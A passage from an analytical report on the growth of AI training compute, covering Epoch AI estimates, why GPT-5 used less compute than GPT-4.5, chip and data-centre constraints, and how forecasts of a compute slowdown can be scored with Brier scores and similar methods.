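|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (nothing larger than Grok 4) | 3.1× | 2.3× |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.5× | 2.8× |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP (fivefold a year since Grok 4) | 4.4× | 4.3× |
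| 10^28 FLOP | 4.9× | 5.2× |

The first row is probably too pessimistic, because developers have far more chips than they did in 2025 and no longer announce how they use them. The last row would require a training run 20 times as large as Grok 4's. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) still put growth at four- to fivefold a year, but acknowledged in a footnote that data on closed models was limited after early 2025.

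### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

There is better evidence of a slowdown among the most capable models, which are not always the largest. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, the model after which Riché had expected growth to slow, came out in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also reports that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of less than 1.6-fold a year, whereas fivefold annual growth would have reached 56 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period.

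This is compatible with fivefold growth in the largest runs because some very large models were not especially good. Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a late-2025 article in Transformer, reports that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, whose 2022 paper had predicted the end of the old trend, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". Anyone who uses training compute to forecast capabilities should therefore choose carefully between the two growth rates.

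The amount of compute used to train GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4. But when Epoch AI explained the GPT-5 decision, it used a cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5, which would pay for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the cost per operation it estimated for Grok 4. Epoch AI considered it very likely that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and that conclusion does not depend on knowing either total exactly.

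Epoch AI's main explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Training has two broad stages: pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and post-training, in which the developer refines how it behaves and solves problems. Until 2024, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models. With these methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost almost nothing because post-training used so little compute to begin with.

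Epoch AI illustrated this with a model that used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could match its overall performance. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests, but it shows why a developer with a fixed number of chips would choose the smaller model.

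OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought it had too little time. Post-training at that scale would have needed many more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a larger model, and more high-quality training problems than OpenAI had collected. Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. (GPT-4.5 was probably itself an attempt at one.)

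OpenAI also had too few chips, according to Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI whom Transformer interviewed. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, a model released in August 2025 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. He estimated that a run of this size would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed them for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users). By one estimate, inference took 44% of its compute.

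A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have been harder still. OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast, so 100 times the compute in the same time needs 25,000 × 100 / 3, or roughly 800,000 H100s. You also pointed out that a hundredfold increase every two years requires compute to grow tenfold a year, which he considered unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years, or nearly fivefold a year, might be feasible. GPT-5 therefore surprised people partly because they expected too much. Even if compute grew fivefold a year, a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute was not due until early 2026.

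### Did growth return to trend?

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and that growth in general would return to trend, "though perhaps not for long". It reasoned that developers could not keep making gains from post-training with so little compute. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and after that tripling post-training would take about as much compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI thought post-training compute could not keep growing this fast for much more than a year. It also allowed that a shortage of good training data or of practice problems might hold overall growth back for longer. OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prediction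 about that model came true.

For pre-training alone, You gave a later date, telling Transformer that he did not expect a new 10^27 FLOP run until 2027. Some people had suggested that xAI had already completed one, but Transformer considered the claim dubious. On his forecast, pre-training would reach this size more than a year later than the fivefold trend implied.

The shortage of chips has eased considerably since then, though. At the speed that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Grok 4, a 10^27 FLOP run takes about 490 million H100-hours, or 228,000 H100s running for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024, of which this run would have used 57%, and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, of which it would have used 13%. OpenAI, at least, therefore seems to have enough chips for a 10^27 run in 2026. Companies may still have preferred to use their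 chips for other things, and one that did such a run might not have announced it.

### The final run and the research behind it

All these estimates cover only the final training run. Developers use much more compute on experiments, on generating artificial training data, and on models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

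These shares are approximate because Denain and Wu had to convert each model's FLOP into dollars by assuming a utilisation and a rental price. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one family of video models, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% without it. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Chips that run experiments spend more time idle, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending. If experiments used their chips half as efficiently as final runs, a 10% share of spending would be an 18% share of operations.

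The final run is such a small part of research compute that its size can change independently of the total. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its main model in 2025 used less training compute than the previous one. Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably taken more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Conversely, a company that puts 10% of its research compute into final runs could make them several times larger without buying any chips if it ran fewer experiments.

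It is also becoming harder to decide which compute counts as part of a training run. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI raised this problem but did not settle it.

### Chips, data centres and budgets

The supply of chips is growing about half as fast as the fivefold trend. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. By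 contrast, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs, which compete with Nvidia's chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Chip sales cover every use of AI, including recommendation systems and inference, so they do not directly limit the largest training run. If runs grow fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's new computing power doubles every year. That can continue for some time because the share is tiny. All the AI chips operating at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s, could have done Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours of training in about 15 hours.

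The largest data centre is a closer guide to the largest possible training run, because training across several sites is less efficient. According to Epoch AI, its computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This estimate rests on only ten record-setting observations, and when Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a doubling time of nine months for the leading AI supercomputers, or 2.5-fold growth a year.

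By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's parent company SpaceX and has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size that fivefold growth since Grok 4 implies, would take the whole site 10 to 14 weeks at 40% to 57% utilisation. A run on the old trend is therefore physically possible in at least one place, but a site is not necessarily a single training cluster, and SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic, among others. The largest site in December 2025 had less capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs it could complete in a month. Twenty of them come to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so even a second Grok 4 would have occupied the site for over a month.

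Frontier companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply. OpenAI disclosed that the power capacity of the data centres it rents rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Taking into account that chips had also become more efficient, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

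Spending and compute can grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys in new AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, tripling spending in a year would increase compute 4.5-fold. But most of this money goes on renting chips, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, so tripling spending may have produced considerably less than a 4.5-fold increase in compute that year.

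| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs, top five language models | since 2020 | 5× (4–6) | 5.2 months |
| Final runs, most state-of-the-art models | March 2023 to September 2025 | under 1.6× | over 18 months |
| OpenAI's computing power | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | about 4× | 6 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023 to late 2026 | 4× | 6 months |
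| OpenAI's spending on compute | to late 2026 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× (2.3–5.1) | 7 months |
| World stock of AI computing power | 2025 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

None of these substitutes is growing fivefold a year, although OpenAI's computing power comes close. If a company's total computing power grows fourfold a year and its largest training run grows fivefold, that run's share of the total rises by a quarter each year.

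### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A run can also grow faster than the computer it uses, simply by lasting longer. Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018 covers 63 frontier models, excluding those that a developer had made by fine-tuning an existing model. To compare the sources of growth, Epoch AI took the logarithm of each one's growth rate and divided it by the sum of all three logarithms, because the sources multiply:

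| Source | Growth per year (80% interval) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× (1.50–1.91) | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× (1.37–1.71) | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36–1.48) | about 27% |

Better utilisation may have added around 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models and left it out. Among the five largest models at any time, the increase in the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth in training compute.

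Run length cannot keep rising because a long run ties the developer to old technology. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date. A run that lasts L years must start L years earlier, with the chips and algorithms of that time. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the extra training from a longer run, and the second is the loss from starting earlier. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance for the same price improves 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later.

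The best length for a training run depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress, which researchers know only roughly. If algorithms improve twofold a year, the best length is about 12 months, and if they improve sixfold, it is less than 6. Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is economic, so a company could exceed it, but it would probably get a worse model for its money.

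If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, a doubling time of 6.5 months. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run about 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. They could do this by building clusters faster or by spreading runs over more sites.

The first option looks difficult in 2027. Until now, the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year and run length 1.4-fold, which together have allowed single-site runs to grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the trend. But Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The size of the largest site should then return to trend around the end of the year, when developers are due to complete two sites with the capacity of about 3.5 million H100s each. For most of 2027, developers will have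 to achieve larger runs by using more of an existing site or by linking several sites, which companies have so far demonstrated only at smaller scales.

The leading companies cannot indefinitely increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. To keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to the analysis, this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

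*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a more precise forecast for one company, OpenAI. It uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast covers experiments as well as final training runs and assumes that compute for the two grows in proportion, which did not happen with GPT-5.

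## How can a forecast with no date or threshold be scored?

A forecast needs a defined quantity, a deadline, a threshold and a probability before it can be scored. "Training runs will stop growing soon" has only a loosely defined quantity. "There is a 70% chance that Epoch AI will list no training run above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2027" has all four, so it can be scored in January 2028 without any dispute about what it meant. Most forecasts about training compute fall between these two.

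The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run large forecasting tournaments. The questions have to pass what he calls the clairvoyance test, meaning that an all-knowing judge could settle them without further explanation. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described such questions as leaving little room for debate once the time is up. A judge who knew the exact size of every training run still couldn't say whether growth had slowed "soon", because only the forecaster knows what "soon" meant.

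Vague wording also makes it hard to prove a forecaster wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. It also describes two common defences of a failed prediction, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. The second defence always works for an undated forecast that training compute will stall, because nothing can grow tenfold a year forever. If a forecast of continued growth covers only "the short term", one more large model may be enough to confirm it.

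Tetlock suspects that prominent pundits leave out conditions, dates and likelihoods to protect their reputations. That seems unlikely to be the main reason here, since Carey, Lohn and Musser all published calculations that anyone could check.

### How graders have dealt with vague forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined the track record of technology forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found he could learn little from it. Some were easy to check, such as a 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and computer networks reached those numbers in different decades.

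Muehlhauser did allow one way to judge an imprecise forecast, by checking whether every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. This is probably the best method for the stall forecasts, but it requires listing the reasonable readings.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to score if nobody has the data to check them. Muehlhauser's examples include a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000. Two sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older. Forecasts of training compute now have a similar problem. Epoch AI projected that, on current trends, there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first deadline is weeks away, but the projection covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, and developers have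 become much more secretive. If the count falls well short of 30, that could mean slower growth or less disclosure.

A question about compute can be written so that the answers can be scored later. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median answer for 2024 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, was $35 million. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Epoch AI's cost estimates had already shown by 2023 that this was too low. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025, nearly 30 times as much. The dates differ slightly, but the forecasts are far enough apart to tell which was closer. The tournament's question still left some room for confusion, because it counted unreleased models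 and the forecasters may not have noticed.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, gives its predictions a named event, a threshold and a deadline of about a year, then grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. One miss was a 2023 prediction that some group would spend more than $1 billion to train a single model. The 2024 edition graded it "Not quite yet — let's give it another year", and the review now describes the prediction as overtaken by events. It found that its misses were more often about timing than direction, but still counted them as misses because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". By that standard, a forecaster who correctly predicts a slowdown but dates it five years too early has also missed.

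The review's verdicts on individual predictions, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, show how much loose wording leaves to the grader's judgement. The graders counted a 2020 prediction of the first model with 10 trillion parameters as a hit because Microsoft had demonstrated training with up to 32 trillion, though a stricter grader might have required a finished model. The 2018 edition predicted that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion. The graders called this partly right but admitted that it was unclear how to evaluate it.

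These predictions also come without probabilities. As Muehlhauser pointed out, being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure and a terrible one for someone who claimed 90%. The review's 48% rate of full hits therefore can't show whether its authors were overconfident.

### The Brier score

When forecasts do have probabilities, the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, the modern form, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives it, is

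Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that in early 2024 three people each gave a probability that a developer would release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, and another probability for more than 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed the first threshold and that no model released by then passed the second.

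| Forecaster's view | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is about to stall | 20% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Growth will continue at a moderate pace | 80% | 30% | 0.07 |
| Growth will return to the 2018 trend | 95% | 90% | 0.41 |

The third forecaster was nearly certain of the first event and right about it, but still has the worst score because of the 90% on the second, since squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

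The Brier score also makes exaggeration a bad strategy. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself". Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, and lower scores are better.

A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its scores for yes-or-no questions are twice as large as in the modern form. On that scale, the ten rain forecasts in his example scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, which is much worse.

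Vague words can't be scored this way unless someone turns them into numbers. If "might" means anything from 10% to 90% and the event happens, the score could be anything from 0.81 to 0.01. Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, proposed that politically balanced panels of readers infer the probability an author meant, publish it, and invite corrections. When the economist Larry Summers wrote that risks "tilt heavily" towards inflation below official targets, the panel read this as 70% to 99% and used 85%, which seems reasonable. But readers took "distinct possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, and the midpoint, 50%, scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

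A panel could also estimate what a forecaster meant by "soon", but it would have to do so before the outcome was known. Anyone who interprets a 2018 forecast in 2026 knows how much compute grew in between, and would find that hard to ignore.

### Four things that a "stall" could mean

Tetlock's advice for questions that are important but vague is to replace them with a cluster of smaller questions that have definite answers. Words such as "slow", "break" and "hit the wall" can stand for at least four different claims about training compute:

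| Claim | Threshold | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth falls below the 2018 pace | 10× a year | The measured growth of the largest runs over a stated period, with its whole interval below 10× |
| Growth returns to the pace of Moore's law | about 1.4× a year | The largest runs take about two years to double, and continue at that pace for several years |
| Runs stop growing | 1× a year | No run beats the record for a stated number of years, and developers disclose enough to rule out a secret one |
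| Compute stops driving AI progress | none in FLOP | Much larger runs with similar data and methods produce models that are no better |

The first claim, a forecast about the growth rate, is by far the easiest to satisfy. Anyone who cites a forecast that growth will "slow" as support for one of the other claims may be attributing to the forecaster a view they didn't hold.

Errors in the compute estimates limit how quickly anyone can tell these claims apart. Even an estimate that Epoch AI labels "Confident" can be off by a factor of three. Two such estimates can be wrong in opposite directions, so the growth between them can be off by a factor of nine. Tenfold and fivefold annual growth diverge by a factor of two each year, so the difference takes a little over three years to exceed that error. Moore's law and no growth diverge by only 1.4-fold a year, so telling them apart takes more than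 six years. A larger sample of models would shorten these times, but one year is too short to test most claims about growth rates.

A forecast of slower growth must also specify how long the slowdown will last. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, record training compute grew more slowly than Moore's law, so someone who predicted a return to that pace in October 2017 would have seemed right in May 2020. But by March 2023, GPT-4 had used about 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, compared with 6.5 times under Moore's law.

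The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the threshold. After GPT-4, training compute for most state-of-the-art models grew at close to the pace of Moore's law, while the largest run grew much faster. The same forecast could therefore be right or wrong depending on whether it refers to "the best models" or "the largest run."

Measuring training compute can't settle the fourth claim, because runs could keep growing while each increase brings less improvement, or stop growing while better algorithms keep progress fast. Comparing models from different companies doesn't help much, because a disappointing large model may just have been badly trained. The best evidence would be a series of runs by one developer that differed only in size, but developers rarely publish such results for their largest models.

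When no objective test exists, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict other people's judgments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends such "intersubjective" measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. Tetlock also described asking forecasters what a panel of experts would conclude at a given date. For example, a panel could vote at the end of 2028 on whether compute was still the main driver of AI progress. The result would be definite, but it would measure expert opinion, which could be wrong.

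### "At most ten years" and "may already have begun"

Carey's conclusion that the old trend could last "at most" ten years is an upper bound. Someone who thought growth had already slowed could have agreed with him, and so could someone who expected the trend to last another nine years. The forecast is wrong only if the trend lasts longer than ten years.

Treated as a forecast, this bound implies a near-zero probability that compute will still be doubling every 3.5 months after July 2028. If the trend continued from AlphaGo Zero until then, a training run in July 2028 would need about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, or 40 million times as much as Grok 4. Almost anyone who did the arithmetic would give the same probability and get the same nearly perfect Brier score, so the question can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. A tighter bound excludes more possibilities and deserves more credit if it holds.

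If growth slows long before an upper bound, the bound is still correct, but it would be unfair to count the early slowdown as either a correct prediction of the date or a miss. Carey's "3.5-10 years" is easy to misread as a range of likely dates, but both ends are upper bounds. A forecast of when the trend would break would need probabilities for several dates, such as a 50% chance by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2023.

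A warning that a break "may already have begun" is hard to get wrong for a different reason. It is right whether the break has already happened or happens later, and because of the word "may", it isn't clearly wrong even if there is no break at all. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the break also spans almost three years, so anyone who issued such a warning in that time can cite it as support.

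Lohn and Musser's paper gives a deadline for the trend to break, then adds "if it hasn't done so already". The fairest way to score this is as two claims. The first, that the trend has already broken, is about the present and deserves credit as an observation if the data available at the time supported it. The second, that it will otherwise break by January 2025, counts as a forecast only if the trend hadn't already broken.

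A conditional forecast can generally be scored only if its condition is met, and the condition has to be as clear as the prediction. Tetlock and colleagues pointed out that "all else equal" never holds outside a laboratory. Garfinkel's forecast assumed no major changes to the status quo, and people could argue indefinitely about whether ChatGPT was such a change.

### Three simple rules, two starting points

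Brier scores are for forecasts that give probabilities. If a forecast instead implies a size for a future training run, one can measure its error directly. *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance* (Zarnowitz, 1967), a study of economic forecasts, argued that perfect accuracy is unattainable and that simple extrapolations are a more realistic standard.

This standard can be hard to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 questions to be settled in its 2022 tournament, which also asked about compute spending. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat either a forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Training compute, by contrast, changes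 quickly.

Three rules are natural for training compute: it doubles every 3.4 months as in OpenAI's 2018 trend, it doubles every two years as in Moore's law, or it stays the same. A convenient measure of error is the number of orders of magnitude between the projection and the actual value:

error = log₁₀(C₀ × 2^(m/T)) − log₁₀(C₁)

C₀ is the compute of the starting model, C₁ is the compute of the later model, m is the number of months between them, and T is the doubling time. With no growth, the factor 2^(m/T) is 1. An error of +1 means the projection was ten times too high, and −1 means it was ten times too low.

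For example, GPT-4 came 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. At one doubling every 3.4 months, that is 19.1 doublings, which would take AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to about 9 × 10^28. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, so the projection is roughly 4,500 times too high, an error of +3.7. The table gives the errors for all three rules, starting from AlphaGo Zero and from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP):

| Start | Target | Months | 3.4-month doubling | Two-year doubling | No growth |
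|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-4 | 65 | +3.7 | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Grok 4 | 93 | +4.7 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 34 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 62 | +2.3 | −2.4 | −3.2 |

The choice of starting model can make either side look wrong. When the forecasts start from AlphaGo Zero, Moore's law is the most accurate of the three and OpenAI's trend is the least accurate, behind even the assumption that training runs would never grow again. When they start from GPT-3, OpenAI's trend is the most accurate and the assumption of no growth is the least accurate.

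The ranking changes mainly because AlphaGo Zero was so large for its time, and much less because of the date. If all three rules start in the same month but from Lohn and Musser's much lower trend line, at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, OpenAI's trend is again the best, with an error at GPT-4 of +1.9, compared with −3.0 for Moore's law and −3.8 for no growth.

Its lead is too small to mean much when the forecasts start from GPT-3, though. At GPT-4, the two growth rules' errors differ by only 0.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1.6), well within the uncertainty of the compute estimates. Moore's law would be ahead if GPT-4 had used less than about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP or, at the later date, if Grok 4 had used less than 4.1 × 10^26, as it would have at 40% utilisation. When the forecasts start from AlphaGo Zero, the two rules are more than two orders of magnitude apart, so estimation errors of this size couldn't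 change which one is ahead.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between doubling every 3.4 months and doubling every two years is doubling about every six months, or fourfold growth a year. The first rule is therefore closer if compute grew by more than fourfold a year, and the second is closer if it grew by less. Compute grew slightly faster than fourfold a year from GPT-3, which explains the near-tie, but only 2.4-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4.

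A rule can also win this comparison and still be inaccurate. Even the smallest error in the table, +1.2, means the projection was 15 times too high. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-3 gives errors of only +0.2 at GPT-4 and +0.4 at Grok 4, but researchers settled on that rate after seeing much of the data. The same rule gives an error of +1.7 at GPT-4 if it starts from AlphaGo Zero instead, which is worse than Moore's law.

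A real forecast should be judged from the starting point its author used or could have known about at the time. That starting point is AlphaGo Zero for a forecast made in July 2018 and GPT-3 or a later model for one made in January 2022. Forecasts from those two years therefore can't be ranked together by error, even when they concern the same future model.

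## Were the stall forecasters partly right?

Carey, Pesenti, and Lohn and Musser all expected growth in training compute to fall below its 2018 rate, and it did. The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* is therefore mistaken about training compute when it states the common view that "every time people predicted slowdowns, they were wrong." But the forecasters were much less accurate about why growth would fall, how much companies would pay for a single model, and what slower growth would mean for AI.

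The table therefore scores each forecast on rate (how fast compute would grow), timing (when the change would come), cause (what would bring it about), and implication (what would follow from it).

| Forecast | Rate | Timing | Cause | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 and 2019 | None given | "Short term" is undefined | Cost as an eventual limit: plausible | Prepare for rapid gains: right |
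| Brockman, 2018 | Wrong, about 1,000 times too high | Wrong | Wrong that proven hardware would be enough | AI would keep advancing fast: right |
| Carey, 2018 | Right | Right, but the bound was loose | Not supported | Perhaps only slow growth afterwards: wrong so far |
| Garfinkel, 2018 | None of his own | Too vague | Taken from Carey | AI progress would slow: probably wrong |
| Pesenti on growth, July 2019 | Right | No date | Wrong that budgets were near their peak | Software would have to do more: partly right |
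| Pesenti on cost, December 2019 | Wrong, runs passed his ceiling | No date | Wrong that nobody could pay | AI would "hit the wall": wrong so far |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Right | The break probably came before they wrote | Not supported for that break | Efficiency over compute: about half right |
| Riché, 2024 | No data to score it | The clearest slowdown came before GPT-5 | Building time: partly; electricity: little evidence | More compute for answering: right |
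| Epoch AI, 2025 | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |

Epoch AI expected fivefold growth in training runs to last another one to two years, so its forecast is only now coming due.

### The end of tenfold growth

Brockman's forecast is the easiest to check, and it was far too high. He told Congress in June 2018 that the trend would last five more years, and his phone-battery comparison implied 125,000-fold growth by mid-2023. Compute grew about 125-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, the largest known run at that date. Even from the lower starting point of Lohn and Musser's trend line, the forecast would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by June 2023, about 150 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4's true total were 31 times that estimate, the limit of its "Speculative" label, it would still be well below the trend line.

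In his written testimony, Brockman based the forecast on new hardware and better ways of using many chips at once. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups, and he expected their products to keep the trend going. His more cautious claim, that existing technology allowed "substantial increases" each year for at least five years, proved correct.

OpenAI's own wording is harder to fault. OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term. That was a claim about how much the evidence of May 2018 could support, so one outcome can't refute it. Someone who was 90% sure that the trend would stop would have had a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), against 0.25 for someone who gave it a 50% chance. But in May 2018 there was little published reason for such confidence, and when Carey gave a reason two months later, his nearest deadline was still more than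 three years away.

The 2019 addendum deserves less leniency because OpenAI repeated that it was difficult to be confident the growth would stop, even though the newest record in its data was about two years old. At the old rate, the largest training run would have grown more than a hundredfold in that time.

The forecasts of slower growth were right by a wide margin. Since 2018, training compute for the largest models has grown between fourfold and fivefold a year on most estimates. Compute for notable language models grew close to tenfold a year while they were catching up, but this doesn't support Brockman's claim, which was about the largest training runs.

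### Warnings that came after the break

The forecasters' timing is much less impressive. Epoch AI dates the break to around 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Carey wrote in July 2018 and Pesenti spoke in July 2019, so both may have been predicting something that had already started. Lohn and Musser wrote in January 2022, more than two years after the interval ends.

Lohn and Musser deserve only a little credit for reading the data as a sign that the slowdown "may have already begun", because Lyzhov had argued nine months earlier that the trend was over, and their own paper also describes the doubling as continuing up to GPT-3. They set a deadline of about January 2025 for the trend to break if it had not already done so. It probably had, so the deadline did not test their forecast.

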